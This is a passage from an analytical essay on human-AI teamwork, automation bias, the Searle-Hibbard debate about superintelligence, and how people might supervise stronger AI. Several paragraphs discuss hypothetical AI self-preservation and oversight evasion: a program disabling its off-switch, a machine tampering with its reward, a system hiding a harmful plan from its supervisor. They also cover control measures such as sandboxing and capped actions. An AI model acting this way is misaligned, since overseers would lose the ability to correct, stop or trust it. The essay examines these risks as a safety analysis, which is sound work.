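*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model's usefulness can depend heavily on the person supplying the information. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When language models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. Many left out important details or didn't pick out the right suggestion from the model's replies.

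All these studies used models that developers have since replaced. With a newer model, users might get better questions and need to know less about what matters. The model would probably also score higher alone, making it harder for doctors to improve on its answers to written cases.

### How often researchers step in

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that the claim relies on the company's own measurements.

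OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, its researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI system classified the tasks and judged whether they had succeeded, and the analysis excluded those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary, and no outside group has checked this figure.

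Researchers may step in to save time or because they have changed their minds, so the number doesn't mean that more than half of the tasks would have failed without help. An intervention could also be anything from a brief hint to a complete change of approach. To find out how much the interventions contributed, OpenAI would have to give agents the same tasks with and without human help.

The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, and by mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. But high-level planning made up very little of what they wrote. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. This is consistent with experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering but gave up on their most ambitious ideas too early.

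OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. A standard formula from computing shows why. If machines do a share p of the work s times faster, and people do the rest at the same speed as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose machines do 80% of a project ten times faster. The project then goes about 3.6 times faster, and people's part takes up 71% of the total time instead of 20%. Even if the machines' part took no time at all, the project would go only five times faster. So people can matter more to the pace of research while doing a smaller share of the work. This calculation doesn't cover whether people do their part well, or whether a machine will be able to take it over later.

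### What a person can add besides accuracy

People can help by setting the goal, even when their answers are less accurate than the machine's. The rules set the goal in chess, and the researchers set it in the trials of diagnosis, so neither kind of evidence measures how much it helps to have a person choose it. A patient may prefer a treatment that leaves her able to work over one that gives her a few more months to live, and diagnostic skill can't settle that for her. OpenAI's account describes people setting priorities but doesn't test whether a machine would choose worse ones.

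People may also have information that the machine lacks. A doctor can notice that a patient is limping or seems afraid of her husband, but a written case contains only what the writer thought worth including, so trials that use written cases can't measure this advantage. The Kenyan study included it, since the clinicians saw real patients, but without results for the model alone, nobody can tell how much it contributed. Bean and colleagues measured what happens when a machine has to get its information from a person, and found that a great deal was lost.

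A person might also catch the machine's rare but serious failures. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the rest, so they evidently missed many of the errors, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

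Errors in half of the cases are frequent, though, and people may be even less alert when a machine is nearly always right. Ordinary trials are also too small to study rare failures. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 1,000, a trial with 300 different cases has a 26% chance of including at least one such mistake (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

The last contribution people make is accountability, meaning that someone has to explain a decision and answer for its consequences. The chess results, diagnosis trials and OpenAI figures don't measure this. A hospital may need a doctor to sign off on a diagnosis even if the machine is more accurate, because a patient can ask the doctor for reasons, complain about her or take her to court. But if the doctor has no time to check the diagnosis or can't tell when it is wrong, her signature doesn't make it safer, and she takes the blame for a decision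 the machine effectively made.

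## What the debates imply for claims about superintelligence

A superintelligence would outperform people at nearly everything, not just at chess or programming contests. People disagree about whether such a machine could exist and whether it would be dangerous, and their answers often depend on their views about machine minds. Some think a machine without a mind couldn't threaten anyone, or could never become that capable. Others think any machine that capable must have a mind, or that people who use AI will keep up with such a machine.

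In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defines AI as an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers thinks that machines can have minds, but his argument that superintelligence is likely doesn't depend on this. He stipulates that behaviour alone determines how intelligent a system is, which lets him set aside Searle's and Block's objections. He argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

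### Whether a machine without a mind could be dangerous

In 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books, in the same article that provoked Floridi's letter. Bostrom had warned that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. Searle thought this was not a real danger, for roughly the following reasons:

1. A superintelligent computer could set out to destroy people by itself only if it had a real motive.
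2. Only a conscious being has real motives.
3. Running a program doesn't make a computer conscious.
4. Therefore, superintelligent computers won't set out to destroy people by themselves.

Searle accepted that unconscious behaviour is enough for many purposes. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes him in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) as asking who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess. Searle could also easily imagine robots programmed by a conscious person to kill everyone they saw. He ruled out only a computer that killed people because of its own beliefs and desires.

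The third premise leaves open that a computer's hardware might make it conscious. Searle rejected this possibility on biological grounds, but he didn't rule out all conscious machines. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) reproduces a passage in which he compares an artificial brain to an artificial heart, which pumps blood without any muscle tissue. He thought an artificial brain might likewise produce consciousness, so on his account engineers might one day build a machine with real malice.

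Some readers found Searle's argument reassuring. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, concludes that computers are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up, because they don't want anything. He argues that a computer won't object if people change its instructions to stay in charge of it. Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen also defends Searle's case against Bostrom, arguing that information always depends on minds that interpret it. But his claim is about meaning, and a machine can do damage even if its internal states mean nothing.

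Unlike a table, a program can choose actions by their likely results, so the comparison with furniture is misleading. Suppose a program picks whichever plan is most likely to complete its task, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. A plan that leaves the switch alone can succeed at most 80% of the time. If a plan that disables the switch would succeed 95% of the time, the program will pick it, whether or not it resents being switched off, unless its designers have given it a reason not to.

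Hibbard replied to Searle that the danger of AI comes from its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Self-driving cars can kill people, which is why Google put so much effort into making its cars safe. Hibbard expected much greater danger from computers that run the world economy and keep everyone company. He worried that a machine might change the source of its approval instead of doing its job. For example, a machine rewarded for pleasing people might alter the people if that were easier. He also thought that people competing with one another would use such machines carelessly.

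Searle wrote that inner processes matter and behaviour does not, and Hibbard accused him of getting this backwards. The accusation is slightly unfair, because Searle was writing about building an artificial brain. If the aim is to create consciousness, good behaviour doesn't show that the project has succeeded. But Hibbard's criticism does apply to Searle's first premise. A computer may not be able to "set out" to kill anyone in the full sense of the phrase, but if it killed people without setting out to, the harm to them would be the same.

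The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, makes a similar point in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It uses a machine's "goals" as shorthand for the outcomes the machine brings about rather than others. In this sense, Deep Blue has the goal of winning at chess. Someone trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue controlled a robotic knight that could crush her, would care which outcomes it promoted and how well, not whether it was literally playing chess. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that his definition was neutral about consciousness and that "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his concerns. According to MIRI, Searle's review of the book doesn't mention these passages.

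MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains how harm could come about without malice. A system may control many things while its objective includes only some of them, and it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose that a system divides 100 hectares between crops, c, and forest, f, and that its designers told it only to grow as much as possible:

maximise c, where c + f = 100

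The best solution is c = 100 and f = 0, because the designers left forests out of the objective. The system needs no hostility toward forests to reach this solution. A similar accident happened on a smaller scale in 2012, when faulty code caused Knight Capital's trading programs to make millions of trades in 45 minutes, which cost the firm $440 million.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion and uses the term "z-desire" for whatever a machine without a mind has in place of a desire. A chess program that adjusts how it scores positions by playing against itself might come to favour putting both rooks on the same file, which would be a new z-desire that nobody gave it. Häggström sees no reason why a superintelligent machine couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in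 the same way, for instance because people might interfere with its task. He thinks it would be little comfort to learn that this was not a real desire.

These replies don't show that a superintelligent machine would be harmful. A chess program's new preferences are all about chess, and it would take further argument to show that a more general system would develop dangerous ones. But they do show that Searle's argument doesn't rule out such harm. In 2026 AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised, and people could recognise the problem without deciding whether the agents had motives.

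The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more modest claim in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026). He argues that AI would be safer if people could prove that it had no consciousness. One of his worries is that a machine might believe it was conscious, accept a moral theory on which its own welfare outweighed everyone else's, and conclude that it ought to replace humanity. A machine that knew it wasn't conscious would not have this reason to replace humanity, or a selfish moral reason to resist being switched off. Hoel therefore proposes designing networks so that as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply to them. One way is to make a network more like a lookup table, which has almost no internal processes that such theories could describe.

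This would help only with machines that act on moral reasons. The program that disables its switch to finish its task isn't reasoning about its own welfare, so proof that it has no welfare wouldn't change its choice. Hoel accepts that deception, misuse and other problems would remain, and that even a machine sure it wasn't conscious might resist being switched off if it thought resisting served the greater good. Such designs might also be less capable. If flexible reasoning in language models depends on something like a global workspace, as Anthropic's experiments suggest, removing that structure may weaken the reasoning.

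### Whether a lack of understanding limits performance

Floridi's letter to The New York Review of Books took it for granted that machines can outperform people without understanding anything. Other critics argue that machines lack something they would need to equal human intelligence. The most ambitious recent version comes from the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. As Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*:

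1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model a system of this sort mathematically in a way that allows it to operate inside a computer.
3. Therefore, no computer can equal or exceed human intelligence.

A complex dynamic system, such as the weather, has many parts that keep affecting one another, so its behaviour is very hard to predict. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the obstacles would require a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Landgrebe and Smith kept their core argument in the second edition of 2025, and they claim in their publicity for it that the argument already applies to language models such as ChatGPT.

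Even if both premises are true, the argument needs a third, that a computer can equal human intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without modelling his brain. An imperfect model can also be good enough. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in York on a given afternoon next year, but it can generate a year of realistic Yorkshire weather. Similarly, a machine's reply in a conversation can be good without being the one a particular person would have given.

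Landgrebe and Smith could answer that conversations, markets and friendships are also complex dynamic systems, so a computer could not cope with them in general even if it can cope with chess. This is a better argument because chess, unlike those systems, has fixed rules. But people hold conversations without being able to model them mathematically, and language models have passed Turing tests and out-persuaded elite debaters despite any mathematical obstacle.

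Chalmers argues more generally that building intelligence doesn't require anyone to understand it first, because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and without modelling a brain. Training a neural network is similar. Chalmers admits that critics could reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to repeat. He also points out that his conclusion doesn't require a superintelligence to be an ordinary computer. If brains depend on a process that computers can't carry out, engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same process.

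The record still doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith, because they deny only that a machine could match human intelligence as a whole. Their claim is hard to test, since they can accept any number of machine successes as long as people remain better at something important. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, calls his definition of superintelligence "fuzzy" for a similar reason and recommends looking at specific tasks, where performance is easier to define. Dreyfus's predictions were more useful than a general claim of impossibility because he named the tasks, which also made it easier to show that he was wrong about some of them.

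Other critics make narrower claims that don't imply a permanent limit on machines. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still held in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, but he hopes to build a different kind of AI system that learns how the world works. In the same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that one particular model, OpenAI's latest, had achieved artificial general intelligence. Both can accept that language models win programming contests, and both could cite the two research papers by AI agents that reviewers rejected. It is unclear whether such failures come from the basic design of language models or from the way developers currently train them. Critics have often blamed the design for weaknesses that came from the training.

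The Chinese room argument does not support these critics either, because it sets no limit on how well a machine can perform. A lack of functional understanding does limit performance, but Searle's argument gives no reason why developers could not reduce that lack.

Diminishing returns are a more plausible reason to expect a limit. The usual argument for superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine than itself, which could design a better one still. Chalmers notes that this depends on each increase in intelligence leading to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after n generations

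intelligence = 1.1ⁿ × the starting level

This passes 100 times the starting level after 49 generations. But suppose that the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Then

intelligence = 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21 times the starting level

The improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Nobody knows which of these patterns is closer to the truth, or whether a single number can measure intelligence. But the pattern depends on how hard it is to design better machines, and both conscious and unconscious designers could run into diminishing returns.

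### Whether superhuman performance would show that a machine has a mind

If a machine outdid people at everything, many would conclude that it had a mind. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that machines would say they were conscious and argue about it, and that people would come to believe them. Searle answered in The New York Review of Books that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious". He compared Deep Blue to a steel football robot that nobody could tackle, and said the robot would have no significance for human football.

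On Searle's view, improving a machine's results doesn't give it understanding. If a room that answers as well as a native speaker doesn't understand Chinese, a room that answers faster and writes better poetry doesn't either.

Functionalists reject Searle's view of minds, but they can't rely on performance alone either, because two systems can give the same answers and be organised very differently inside. Chalmers defends functionalism for a "functional isomorph" of a brain, a copy in which a computer element stands in for each neuron, responds to every input as the neuron would, and has the same connections. He argues that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", meaning that systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same conscious states whatever their material. Being a computer is an invariant of this kind, so a simulated computer is a computer, but a simulated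 rainstorm isn't wet because wetness depends on more than the pattern of causes and effects.

His main support for this is the gradual replacement of neurons, as in the case of Otto. If that argument works, a perfect copy of a conscious brain would be conscious. But it doesn't apply to AlphaZero or a language model, since neither is a copy of a brain. To reach a conclusion about a machine that merely outperforms people, a functionalist would need something more like this:

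1. Any system with a certain kind of internal organisation has a mind.
2. This machine has that kind of organisation.
3. Therefore, this machine has a mind.

Performance is not evidence for or against the first premise, which needs support from a theory such as global workspace theory. It supports the second premise only if a system would be unlikely to perform so well without the organisation in question. Superhuman performance is sometimes evidence against a humanlike organisation, as with Deep Blue, which searched far more chess positions than a human could.

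People who expect superintelligence don't need this inference. Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion without mentioning intelligence or minds. It requires only an ability G that helps a system build other systems with more of G, and an ability H that people care about and that increases along with G. For example, G might be programming skill and H might be some kind of scientific reasoning. He warns that increasing G does not automatically increase H, and that an explosion of programming skill might do little for the capacity to be happy.

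Whether a superintelligent machine had a mind would still matter a great deal to how people ought to treat it. MIRI draws a comparison with bears. People can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, and finding out might not change their safety precautions, but it would affect how they should treat the bear. Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication, wrote in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that people already behave as though computers had beliefs and desires, and he considered this a greater danger than a future of truly intelligent machines. Superhuman performance would increase the temptation to attribute beliefs and desires to machines without making that attribution better supported.

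### Whether people with AI will keep pace

Kurzweil saw no conflict between people and machines, because he expected people to become machines themselves. A more modest version of this hope is that people will keep up by using each new AI system as a tool, since better systems will presumably help them more.

The experiments on human-AI teams are a reason for doubt, because people who worked with a stronger AI improved but, on average, still performed worse than the AI did.

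It also matters whom people have in mind when they say that a machine exceeds human performance:

| The machine competes with | What the comparison can show | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People without tools | How the machine compares with human brains | Hardly anyone does serious work this way |
| People with every tool except the machine | Whether it goes beyond what people could already do | The standard rises as other tools improve |
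| People who can also use the machine | Whether people still contribute | The machine can't win if they simply copy it |

The fairest test of a claim to superintelligence is usually to compare the machine with people who have every tool except that machine. If people had no tools, a calculator would be superhuman at arithmetic, which is true but unimpressive. If they could use the machine itself, they could match it by copying its output, so nothing could ever count as superintelligent. The comparison should also specify which year's tools people have, because people with last year's AI systems are much harder to beat than people with only a search engine.

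Chalmers measures AI+ against present-day humans. He also counts a person as partly artificial if technology, such as a brain implant, has become part of how she thinks. If such people became more intelligent than anyone alive today, they would qualify as AI+. So people keeping up with machines by merging with them would be one way for Chalmers's prediction to come true.

Chalmers thinks that people in a world with superintelligent machines could become extinct, live apart from them, live among them as inferiors or become superintelligent themselves. He finds the last option the most attractive, but he expects biological brains to be too slow, so people would eventually have to replace their brains completely. Whether anyone would survive this depends on who is right in the dispute between Searle and the functionalists. The resulting systems would almost certainly be conscious if the functionalists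 are right, but not if consciousness requires biology. In that case no conscious person would be left, and it would be odd to say that people had kept up with the machines.

Most people are more concerned with whether they could supervise a machine stronger than they are. The team results are discouraging if the supervisor's job is to raise average accuracy, but her job may instead be to prevent disasters.

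Suppose that a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets ten wrong. Nine of the errors are minor and cost 1 unit each, while the other is a disaster that costs 1,000. A supervisor overrules 50 decisions. She prevents the disaster and four minor errors, but turns 45 correct decisions into minor errors. The number of errors rises from 10 to 50, so accuracy falls from 99% to 95%, but the total cost falls from 1,009 to 50. Now let q be her chance of catching the disaster, with everything else the same. Her work adds 41 minor errors overall, so it is worthwhile if

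1,000 × q > 41

She therefore needs only about a 4% chance of catching the disaster.

The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of q, and the experiments on teams provide little evidence about it, partly because the AI systems were not trying to hide their mistakes. If a stronger system produced a harmful plan that looked sensible to its supervisor, q could be close to zero. The doctors who missed deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice give reason to worry about this. Supervisors also need time to intervene. Knight Capital lost nearly $10 million a minute, so even a supervisor who understood the problem perfectly would have had to act very quickly.

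Supervisors don't have to check every decision, however. They can limit what a system is able to do, as a bank can cap the size of a trade without knowing whether it is a good one. Chalmers suggests starting AI systems in a virtual world with little contact with the real one, and giving them more access gradually. Checking a solution can also be much easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't have solved the hardest problem at AtCoder can still run the machine's program on the test cases and see whether it passes, but she has no such test for a plan whose results will take 20 years to appear.
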